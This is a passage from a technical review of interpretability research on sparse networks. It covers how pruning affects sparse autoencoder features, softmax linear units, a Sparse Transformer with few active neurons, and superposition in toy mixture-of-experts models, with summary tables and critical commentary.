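| Model | Pruning | Perplexity before and after | All latents surviving | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
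| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 52% | 76% | 15% |
| | Wanda, 30% | 64 → 822 | 67% | 85% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21% | 27% | 13% |
| | Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 79% | 87% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 18 → 2,583 | 51% | 77% | 2% |
| | Wanda, 50% | 18 → 53 | 71% | 91% | 23% |

Latents that rarely fired survived pruning much better than those that fired often. When the latents were grouped into fifths by firing rate, the rank correlation between firing rate and survival was −0.8 or stronger in 15 of 17 conditions. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they depend on weights that many features share, while rare features rely on more specific combinations of weights.

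Some latents may have matched because the two SAEs started from the same random directions. SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts matched on only 1–4% of their latents, so 67% agreement between SAEs trained on two different models would be odd unless they had something else in common. Borobia and colleagues used a single random seed as the reference for these comparisons, so the two SAEs probably shared a starting point. A latent that rarely fires gets few updates during training and may stay near its starting direction in both SAEs. It would then count as a survivor whatever pruning did to the model. Matching SAEs with different starting points would test this explanation.

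Wanda's advantage is harder to explain this way, because a shared start would help both methods. But preserving more features does not guarantee better performance. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more latents than magnitude pruning but left the model with worse perplexity.

In a further test, removing any of the 100 best-matched latents changed the model's predictions about as much as removing any of the 100 worst-matched ones, with average effects in Gemma 3 of 0.695 and 0.696. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its importance. However, the measured effect seems to include the error from passing the activations through the SAE, which left 37% of their variance unexplained. Most latents are also inactive on any given token, so this error could easily hide a real difference between the groups.

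### Reusing a dense model's SAE

Training SAEs is expensive, so people who prune a model would like to keep using the SAEs they already have. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, derived a limit on how much worse an unchanged SAE can become. Let ε² be the average squared change that pruning causes in a layer's output, as in the four-weight example but added up over all outputs. Then

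error after pruning ≤ error before + (1 + L) × ε,

where the errors are root-mean-square reconstruction errors and L is the fastest rate at which the SAE's output can change with its input. Magnitude pruning minimizes ε² only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equal in size. Wanda allows for different sizes, and SparseGPT also allows for correlations.

The inequality is only a rough guide. It assumes that L is finite, which is not strictly true of the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, because their latents jump from zero when they cross a threshold. It also covers pruning only one layer.

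Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B and measured how well existing SAEs worked at every layer. They used explained variance to measure reconstruction and bias removal to test an intervention. The bias-removal test takes a classifier that has learned a false cue, such as using gender to predict profession, and measures how much of the cue's influence disappears when the ten most relevant latents are set to zero.

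| Layers | Measure | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–8) | Explained variance | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | Bias removal | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Middle (9–17) | Explained variance | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| | Bias removal | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late (18–25) | Explained variance | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| | Bias removal | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

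Magnitude pruning did the most damage, as predicted. But Wanda did slightly better than SparseGPT on both measures throughout, even though SparseGPT comes closer to minimizing ε². Interventions can also fail when reconstruction is good. In the middle layers, magnitude pruning reduced the explained variance by 11% but the bias-removal score by 57%.

Reconstruction is an even poorer guide to whether the model still works. Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of Gemma 3's weights, which raised its perplexity from 64 to 34,020, and found that an existing SAE still explained about 98% of the variance.

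On average across all three pruning methods and eight measures, SAEs in the middle layers deteriorated most. This was also true when Gupte and colleagues removed 25% or 40% of the weights. But magnitude pruning reduced explained variance slightly more in the late layers than in the middle ones. The middle layers had the lowest ε² from their own weights, so the damage probably comes from earlier layers through the residual stream. That damage also reaches the late layers, but Gupte and colleagues suggest that it affects them less because they mainly turn a finished representation into an output. The theory does not explain this difference.

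If damage in early layers spreads to later ones, it makes sense to prune early layers less. Gupte and colleagues tried a schedule in which the share of weights removed rises from 20% at the start of the network to 60% by the middle layers and stays there, for an average of 50%. Compared with removing 50% everywhere, this lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text, so its SAEs may not work any better, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

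Retraining the SAE on the pruned model may not help much. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) did this in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B after Wanda had removed half their weights. The new SAEs were only slightly better overall than the old ones, as one would expect if Wanda leaves most feature directions roughly unchanged.

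### Why skills are hard to cut out

Pruning could in principle remove one skill and keep another if each had its own neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using small networks that had learned two unrelated groups of tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even. They removed whole neurons, starting with those that mattered least for the first group, then briefly retrained the network on that group. This often restored some performance on the second group too, so pruning had not fully removed that skill. The network's random starting weights strongly affected how entangled the two skills were.

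They then trained the model further with a penalty called group lasso before pruning it. The penalty adds up, over all neurons, the length of the vector of weights into and out of each neuron. Suppose one neuron's vector has length 1. Replacing that neuron with two copies, each with its weights and bias multiplied by 0.71, would leave the network's function unchanged, because each copy would produce half the original output. A penalty on squared weights would also stay the same, but group lasso would rise from 1 to 1.41. Group lasso therefore favours putting a computation in fewer neurons.

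After 10,000 steps of this training on the first group of tasks, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without losing the skill they wanted to keep. They could not recover the other skill at any level of pruning. Some of the forgetting may have come from training on only one skill rather than from the penalty.

Results on a language model were less clear. Removing MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B quickly raised its loss on Python code. Group lasso made the model more tolerant of pruning, but pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient. After moderate retraining, removing random neurons worked about as well as removing the ones with the lowest importance scores. This suggests the model has no clear set of "Python neurons", or at least none that can be found with these scores. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their other skills.

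A skill can also depend on neurons outside its known circuit. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) studied the GPT-2 circuit, described in 2022, that picks the right one of two names. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons left all 26 of the circuit's attention heads in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, far below chance, because heads that copy a name attended to the wrong one. It is unclear why removing these neurons had this effect. The procedure removed those with the smallest input weights, but the paper attributes the failure to the loss of the largest neurons.

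### Pruning afterwards compared with sparse training

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) directly tested whether pruning makes circuits smaller. Zhang used Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of a vision transformer's weights, retrained it to recover accuracy, and searched for a small circuit for each of 100 image classes. Zhang required the circuits in every model to reproduce that model's own decisions equally well, and limited the normalization shortcut that Drori had found in language models.

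The circuits in the 70%- and 90%-sparse models contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, roughly the reduction expected from removing that share of all weights. But they contained slightly more nodes, 15.6–15.9% of the network's total compared with 15.0%. The surviving weights split more cleanly into modules, but this did not make the circuits simpler. The pruned models were also more fragile. Replacing a random 10% of nodes with their averages left the dense model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models with about half, and the 90%-sparse models with almost none. This fragility could make the pruned models' circuits look larger than they are.

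Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits after sparse training, but they counted edges, so their results are hard to compare with these. Drori's replication counted nodes and still mostly found smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around a limit on weights, while pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without that limit. The group-lasso results in small networks fit this explanation.

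The contrast is still tentative because the networks differ in other ways. The pruned models kept at least a tenth of their weights, while the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues kept a thousandth and were much wider than dense models of similar capability. Retraining with the zeros in place also does not always add interpretable units. Frankle and Bau retrained their networks almost from the start after each round of pruning, and the networks gained none. However, a network may not need to be sparse from the start. When Draye and colleagues made the attention of trained models sparse through further training, the resulting connections matched the strongest ones in the dense model better than chance, but only to a limited extent, which suggests that the models had partly reorganized.

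No published study seems to have pruned a dense model, trained a sparse one with the same architecture, data and number of weights, and compared their features or circuits. Yan and colleagues came close with GPT-2 Small, but they factorized the dense model's matrices instead of pruning them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared the performance of two closely matched models. They trained a dense model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights with Wanda and retrained it on another 50 billion. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 68.1%, compared with 67.2% for a model that had the sparse architecture throughout training and saw the same 250 billion tokens. These two models would suit a comparison of features, but Xu and colleagues measured only perplexity and accuracy.

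## Language models with few active neurons

Besides limiting a network's connections through pruning or weight-sparse training, one can discourage distributed codes by keeping the weights dense and limiting how many MLP neurons are active for each token. If a layer can use only a few neurons at a time, spreading one feature over several of them leaves fewer for other features. Gao and colleagues combined sparse weights with a mild activation limit that left one unit in four active. Other designs rely on activation sparsity alone and allow a much smaller fraction of neurons to be active.

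### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made an early attempt by changing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. Many transformers use GeLU, which is roughly x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a vector into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest entries. Each entry is then multiplied by its share. For the vector (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is about 0.95, so the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but each neuron's share is only 1/4, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of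 its length. Large entries also suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). The small entries don't reach exactly zero, so the activations are only approximately sparse.

In early tests, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. One would expect this drop in performance if distributed codes let a layer represent more features. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, and the drop disappeared. Across models with 1 to 64 layers, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

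Some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading the passages where it fired most strongly, and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of those firings. In models with up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35% in the ordinary versions to about 60% in the SoLU versions. With 64 layers, it rose from 33% to 42%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 60 neurons per model. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU versions, so normalization may account for part of the gain.

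The researchers also found SoLU models easier to explore, especially in the early layers, where they had made little progress with ordinary models. For example, they found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

### What normalization lets through

LayerNorm subtracts a vector's average and divides by its standard deviation, so its output has the same length whether the input was large or small. In the four-neuron example, it turns (3.8, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), ignoring its learned scale and offset. SoLU shrinks a weaker pattern spread over two neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0), to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which LayerNorm then turns into (1, 1, −1, −1). The spread-out pattern looks negligible in the activations that researchers inspect, but it reaches the next layer with the same length as the concentrated one, 2.

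LayerNorm also cancels the competition between neurons. The softmax denominator divides the whole vector by a single number, and LayerNorm undoes that scaling, so a model that used x × exp(x) instead would produce the same outputs. The denominator affects only the activations before normalization, which the researchers judged.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some features were being "smuggled" through in this way. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text after normalization than before it. The test was informal, covered one neuron and was not blinded, but its result fits the arithmetic. Barez and colleagues still list smuggling as the method's limitation in their 2026 survey.

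Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability because it considered only each neuron's strongest activations. The same problem appears in ordinary models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested neurons in Gemma 3 4B and found that they were about as consistent as the units of a transcoder (a wide, sparse imitation of an MLP layer) at their strongest activations, but noticeably less consistent over the full range. A design that makes neurons consistent at their strongest activations can therefore leave them mixing features at weaker ones.

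### An early negative result on sparse attention

Work on attention also raised doubts about sparse activations. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers with attention functions that can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. Many people had hoped the positions with nonzero weight would show which words a decision depended on.

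These classifiers attend to hidden states, each of which already combines information from many words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the input words influenced a hidden state, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). With sparse attention, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.91, so attending to only a few hidden states did not narrow the influence to a few words. On film reviews, making attention sparser also weakened the correlation between attention and other measures of a word's importance. Meister and colleagues suggest that the network may respond by spreading information over more hidden states.

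Draye and colleagues later showed that sparse attention could make circuits smaller, but this does not contradict the earlier finding because they did not test whether it identified important input words. In both SoLU and the text classifiers, a limit at one point in the network still allowed mixing elsewhere.

### One active neuron can still be polysemantic

Even an exact limit on the number of active neurons may not make them monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition among the neurons, but many of them were still polysemantic.

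They explain the result with a model that has a single on/off neuron. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each determine the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models, is 3/4 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss because it narrows the options on every input.

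The choice of loss function matters, because both arrangements score exactly 0.5 with squared error on the four token probabilities. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make a language model fully monosemantic and turned to SAEs, which train on squared error.

Their example depends on having too few neurons. With four neurons, one active at a time, the same model could give each feature its own neuron and reach a loss of zero. Real text presumably has more useful features than any layer has neurons, so sharing neurons would still reduce the loss in a wider layer, but it should do so by less. Width alone may not prevent sharing, since Lecomte and colleagues showed that an activation penalty can leave unrelated features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons to separate them.

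### The Sparse Transformer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) strictly limited how many neurons could be active and made the model much wider. All three had worked on the sanity checks described earlier, in which SAEs reconstructed synthetic data well without finding its true features. They wanted a model that was trained on real text and had known units, so that they could test interpretability methods against those units.

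The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP layer has M × 256 neurons and computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

Row i of V_in is neuron i's key, the input direction that activates it, and column i of V_out is its value, the direction it adds to the residual stream. If K = 2 and the ReLU outputs are (0.9, 0, 0.3, 0.6), the layer outputs 0.9 times the first neuron's value plus 0.6 times the fourth's. The layer applies no normalization between TopK and V_out, so suppressed activations remain exactly zero.

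Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. They used seven widths, from M = 1 to M = 64, and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Every 1,000 steps they reset neurons that almost never fired. They mostly analyzed the model with M = 32 and K = 8. Its weights are dense, but at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, or about one in 1,000, are active on a token.

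The limit applies only to the MLP neurons. Their 8,192 values are vectors in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. The typical cosine similarity between two values is at least about 0.06, by the bound on overlaps given earlier. The neurons can therefore be monosemantic while the stream they read from and write to remains in superposition.

### The price in width

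Across the 35 models, the validation loss approximately follows

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015,

with an R² of 0.944. The exponents are small, but the formula shows how much extra width offsets a tighter limit on activity. Suppose K falls from 64 to 8 and the loss is to stay the same. The two losses are equal when

(new width / old width)^0.038 = (64/8)^0.015,

so the width must grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038) = 8^0.39, or about 2.3. Taking both exponents at the ends of their 95% confidence intervals gives a range from about 1.9 to 3.0.

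Without widening, the formula predicts that the same change in K raises the loss by about 3%, from 1.40 to 1.44 at M = 32. The measured loss at M = 32 and K = 8 was 1.466. The formula's error there is more than half the increase it predicts, so the factor of 2.3 is a rough average over the grid.

The factor also compares one sparse model with another. The size difference is larger when the comparison is with a dense model, which has no limit on activity. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had M = 4, or 1,024 neurons per layer, while the main model needed 8,192, eight times as many. The main model's MLP layers have about 4.2 million weights each, compared with about 0.5 million in the dense model. TopK saves some computation because the output step uses only eight neurons' values, but the model still has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest.

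Widening further also becomes less useful because more neurons are dead, meaning they almost never fire. With K = 8, 3.5% of neurons were dead at M = 32 and 22.9% at M = 64. Korznikov and colleagues suggest using mixture-of-experts layers to get the extra width with less compute.

Larger models can also run with few active neurons. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, a 2026 paper mainly about speed, describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an L1 penalty on its MLP activations. The penalty was light enough to preserve performance, but the MLP layers still averaged fewer than 30 nonzero activations per token.

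Making the residual stream itself sparse seems to hurt performance more. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, kept only 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 channels nonzero after each layer except the last two. Their largest model, with 24 layers, had a perplexity of 11.63 on held-out web text, compared with 9.33 for the ordinary version. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions was 33%, compared with 64% for the ordinary version. The science result does not support the paper's description of accuracy as competitive across its benchmarks.

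Neurons in the TopK models responded to a narrower range of tokens. By an entropy measure, a typical neuron's activation was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 400 to 1,100 tokens, compared with more than 10,000 for early layers of the ordinary model. Some of this difference is automatic, because a neuron that is zero most of the time can respond to fewer tokens.

### How well people and models can describe the neurons

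Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, read the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and wrote a description of that neuron. Using only the description, it then had to sort 20 new passages into ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was inactive.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Share sorted correctly | 95% confidence interval |
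|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so the sparse model is 0.366 above chance, while the dense model with equal loss is only 0.105 above. Width alone helped a little, but the limit on activity accounts for most of the improvement.

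The test may still favour the sparse model. Without TopK, a neuron can be weakly active on a large share of tokens, and a description based on its strongest activations covers those cases poorly. TopK removes most weak activations. The results of Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that dense neurons would also score better if the test counted only their strongest activations. Applying the same cut-off to the dense models would show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from discarding weak activations.

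The researchers also looked at 20 random neurons by hand, at several levels of activation, and found a readable concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", one to the moral at the end of a story and one to loud noises. The concepts are mostly specific words and narrative conventions, as one would expect from the training data. Some neurons may still mix concepts at low activations. One fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow", but at about a tenth of its peak it also fires on words such as "It" and "that" in ordinary sentences.

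Specialized neurons may not require the finished network to be sparse. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 3 million parameters on the same kind of stories. They trained each model on the sum of two losses, one for the ordinary model and one for a version that kept only the few most relevant neurons and attention units. After training, they removed the limit on active units. The resulting models had smaller circuits and more specialized neurons than an ordinary model, although their activations were less sparse overall.

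### Small circuits for single predictions

Korznikov and colleagues next looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could reproduce it with all other neurons set to zero. With just eleven neurons, the model reached about 95% of the original probability. Setting only those eleven to zero reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value.

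The circuit is easy to follow. In the early layers, some neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", and others respond to named characters or to hunger. Later neurons promote verbs in general, and still later ones promote "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

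Korznikov and colleagues tested 16 prompts. Fifteen reached 95% of the original probability with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. Removing the circuit had less effect on some prompts. For example, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about brushing hair, but about 90% of the original probability remained without them. They interpret this as a sign of redundant pathways, which means some predictions still rely on a distributed code.

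These numbers are not comparable with the circuit sizes of Gao and colleagues, because each circuit here explains one prompt, while theirs had to handle every example of a task. The count of 12 also includes only MLP neurons, not attention. Those 12 are chosen from far fewer than the model's 40,960 MLP neurons, since at most about 400 can be active on a ten-word prompt if each word is one token.

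This also weakens one of the controls. Removing 11 random neurons hardly changed the probability of "eat", but on average only about 0.1 of those neurons would have been active on the prompt. A better control would remove 11 random active neurons. Like the search that Drori criticized, this one sets excluded neurons to zero and selects the circuit by its output. The test on the hunger neuron is better evidence, because changing that neuron had the effect that its description predicts.

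### Recovering the known neurons

The Sparse Transformer is mainly useful for testing other methods. Its MLP output is, by construction, a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, and SAEs are built on the assumption that activations have this form. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The SAE was trained to reconstruct the layer's output, and the transcoder to predict that output from the layer's input.

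For each true value vector, they found the most similar learned direction, then averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Since 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, the SAE recovered some of the structure but missed much of it. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also about a quarter of the SAE's. The transcoder recovered the keys less accurately than the values, with an average similarity of 0.564.

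The transcoder has an advantage because it has the same form as the layer it imitates and could in principle copy it exactly. To check whether this advantage explained the result, the researchers repeated the test with 4 and 16 active latents and with two other SAE designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The transcoder no longer matched the layer's form in these tests, but it still did better every time. With four active latents, for example, it scored 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378.

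The layer's output probably contains enough information for the SAE to have scored better. For eight active neurons out of 8,192, the sparse recovery expression given earlier, k log(d/k), comes to about 55 dimensions before a constant factor, and the output has 256. In the sanity checks, a TopK SAE recovered almost all the directions from a tighter synthetic code with equally common features. The neurons of a trained model probably fire in related groups, so an SAE trained only on their sums can lower its error by learning combinations of neurons. A transcoder also receives the layer's input, which determines when each neuron fires, and this can help it separate them.

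Results from ordinary models support part of this account. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In most of them, a distinct group of latents matched single MLP neurons in both their read and write directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, this group made up 58% to 83% of all latent activations. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starts, most of the latents that appeared both times belonged to this group. The other latents varied more between runs, and in one type of transcoder many stayed close to their random starting directions.

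This makes the Sparse Transformer test slightly less general than it seems. If transcoders tend to find neurons in any model, they should do well wherever the correct features are single neurons. A dense model may also use features spread over many neurons, and success on this test does not show that transcoders would find those. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents for many two-word phrases that no single neuron represented, but they are unsure whether the original model uses these as features.

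### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

In the last experiment, Korznikov and colleagues distilled a sparse layer into a dense one to see what happened to its neurons. They trained a new MLP with 1,024 neurons and no TopK to produce the same outputs from the same inputs as the middle MLP layer, which has 8,192 neurons. The new layer left 7.8% of the output's variance unexplained, about eight times as much as the transcoder with 8,192 latents did.

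For each sparse neuron, the researchers averaged every dense neuron's activation over the tokens on which the sparse neuron was active. They scaled these averages to add up to 1 and found that about 20 dense neurons typically accounted for 80% of the total. When they did the same in reverse, they found that about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's total. These numbers are consistent, because 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 links each would give 1,024 dense neurons an average of 160 links.

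This is a distributed code as defined at the start. The four sparse neurons that most influence one dense neuron have nothing obvious in common. They concern body parts after "own", verbs after "they", continuations after "together" and time expressions after "upon".

The weights of a polysemantic neuron in this layer are also roughly a blend of the weights of the sparse neurons it replaced. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the keys and values of the sparse neurons linked to it, giving more weight to stronger links. The result had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 to the dense neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links.

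This is more direct evidence of how compression creates distributed codes than earlier work offered. The sparse neurons came from training on text, unlike the features of a toy model, and their meanings were mostly readable beforehand. The same function also exists in both a sparse and a dense form. The result is a small, concrete example of the proposal that a dense network is a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one.

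The averages for each sparse neuron include the effects of up to seven others that are active at the same time, so the figure of 20 may be too high. Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that often fire together share more dense neurons than those that rarely do. Much of this overlap would arise anyway, because the averages for two such neurons come from many of the same tokens. The comparison of weights is less affected by this problem.

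The distillation also combined two changes, fewer neurons and no limit on how many could be active. The description scores suggest that both matter. Even in the dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one, the neurons were hard to describe. Distilling the sparse layer into a dense one with 8,192 neurons would show how much mixing occurs without a reduction in width.

The result may also not extend to other models, because it comes from one layer of a five-layer model trained only on children's stories, and the dense layer learned to copy a sparse one instead of learning from text. An ordinary model has no sparse layer to copy, so its neurons may become polysemantic for different reasons, including the accidents of initialization that Lecomte and colleagues described. Korznikov and colleagues propose training a larger Sparse Transformer, which would show whether its neurons stay readable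 when the text contains more features than a layer of practical width can separate.

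## Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many separate MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The model therefore selects neurons before computing them, whereas the Sparse Transformer computes every MLP neuron to find the largest few. Developers adopted mixture-of-experts models because they add parameters with little extra computation, but the design may also change how a model represents features.

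### How routing works and why it might reduce superposition

A small router, usually a single matrix, multiplies the token's vector x and gives each expert a score. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into positive weights g_i and adds up the experts' outputs:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts.

If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, a softmax over the two highest scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output is then 0.73 E_1(x) + 0.27 E_2(x), and the other two experts do not run. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, each layer runs eight of its 64 experts, which have 1,024 neurons each. Training often leads the model to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss that penalizes uneven use.

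Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models because these models avoid computing some idle neurons. Suppose two unrelated features each occur on 1% of tokens. In a dense layer, giving each feature its own neuron takes twice as much computation as having them share one. If neurons ran only when their features were present, a shared neuron would run on about 2% of tokens and two dedicated neurons on 1% each. The total computation would be about the same, but dedicated neurons would avoid interference between the features.

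Real models only approximate this condition. OLMoE computes all 8,192 neurons in the eight chosen experts, whichever features are present, and the idle experts still take up memory. The experts also share one residual stream, so the argument applies only to the neurons inside them. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reported finding no direct empirical test of the prediction. Two earlier studies are relevant, though neither makes quite the comparison the argument requires.

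### Superposition in toy experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the toy autoencoder to several experts. Each expert e has its own bias and its own matrix W^e with m rows, and outputs a reconstruction of the whole input. The router uses the feature values directly to select k experts, and the model outputs the weighted sum of their reconstructions. They call a feature monosemantic if its direction does not overlap with those of other features, whether or not it lines up with a neuron.

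In one example, the data had 20 features of decreasing importance, each absent from 90% of inputs. A dense model with six dimensions represented ten of them, and a model with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Any two features could interfere in the dense model, but only features within the same expert could interfere in the mixture-of-experts model.

Chaudhari and colleagues calculated each feature's dimensionality within each expert. Added up over all features and experts, these came to about the total number of dimensions, so both kinds of model used all their space. To compare superposition, they estimated the number of features per dimension as

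(1/k) Σ_e p_e |W^e|² / m,

where |W^e|² is the sum of the squared entries of W^e, roughly the number of features in expert e, and p_e measures how much the router uses that expert. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

The paper then compared four models, each with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model had the most features per dimension, followed by the models with 4 experts of five dimensions, 10 experts of two, and 20 experts of one. The dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixture-of-experts models therefore had less superposition but performed worse than the dense model, despite the paper's suggestion that such models may become more interpretable without losing performance.

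This comparison varies the number of experts more than the share that run, which was 25%, 20% and 25% in the three expert models. The formula may also exaggerate the trend. The paper equates p_e with the average routing weight, and these weights add up to 1. Even if every expert stored exactly one feature per dimension, the formula would give 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three models, which have k = 1, 2 and 5. Setting p_e to how often each expert runs would avoid this, because those frequencies add up to k.

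Elhage and colleagues' argument depends on adding neurons without more compute, and holding the total number of parameters fixed also removes those extra neurons. A second set of experiments matches the argument more closely because it held the number of active parameters fixed and added experts.

### Missing phase changes

The second set used two or three features, experts with one or two dimensions, and one active expert. The number of experts rose from one to the number of features, so the share of experts that were active fell from all to a half with two features, or a third with three. Chaudhari and colleagues varied feature sparsity and the importance of the last feature, trained ten models at each setting, and kept the best one.

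Models with one expert switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension, as the dense toy models did. With more experts, the boundaries between these outcomes were less sharp. One expert usually specialized in the most important feature, and most experts had less superposition than the dense model. When each feature was absent from about 48% to 70% of inputs, all three outcomes were mixed together across neighbouring settings.

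Some of the drop in superposition probably occurs because three one-dimensional experts have as many dimensions as there are features, so each feature could have its own. The blurring could also come from training. Average loss fell as the researchers added experts, but it varied more between neighbouring settings, which they attribute to unstable training. If ten attempts often miss the best solution, a sharp boundary between best solutions would look blurred.

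### How the router's starting weights matter

The features that an expert represents cleanly, without overlap, depend heavily on where the router starts. In models with 20 features and four experts, when each expert started with one feature, that feature was the only one it represented cleanly. When the first expert started with the five most important features, it represented four of them cleanly, while the other experts did not cleanly represent the features they started with. The features were present in 90% of inputs, so a dense model would probably have used little superposition too.

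A larger test used 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models with ordinary random starting weights and 100 in which each expert started with a set of features.

| Clean features in an expert | Experts out of 1,000, random start | Experts out of 1,000, assigned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 56 |

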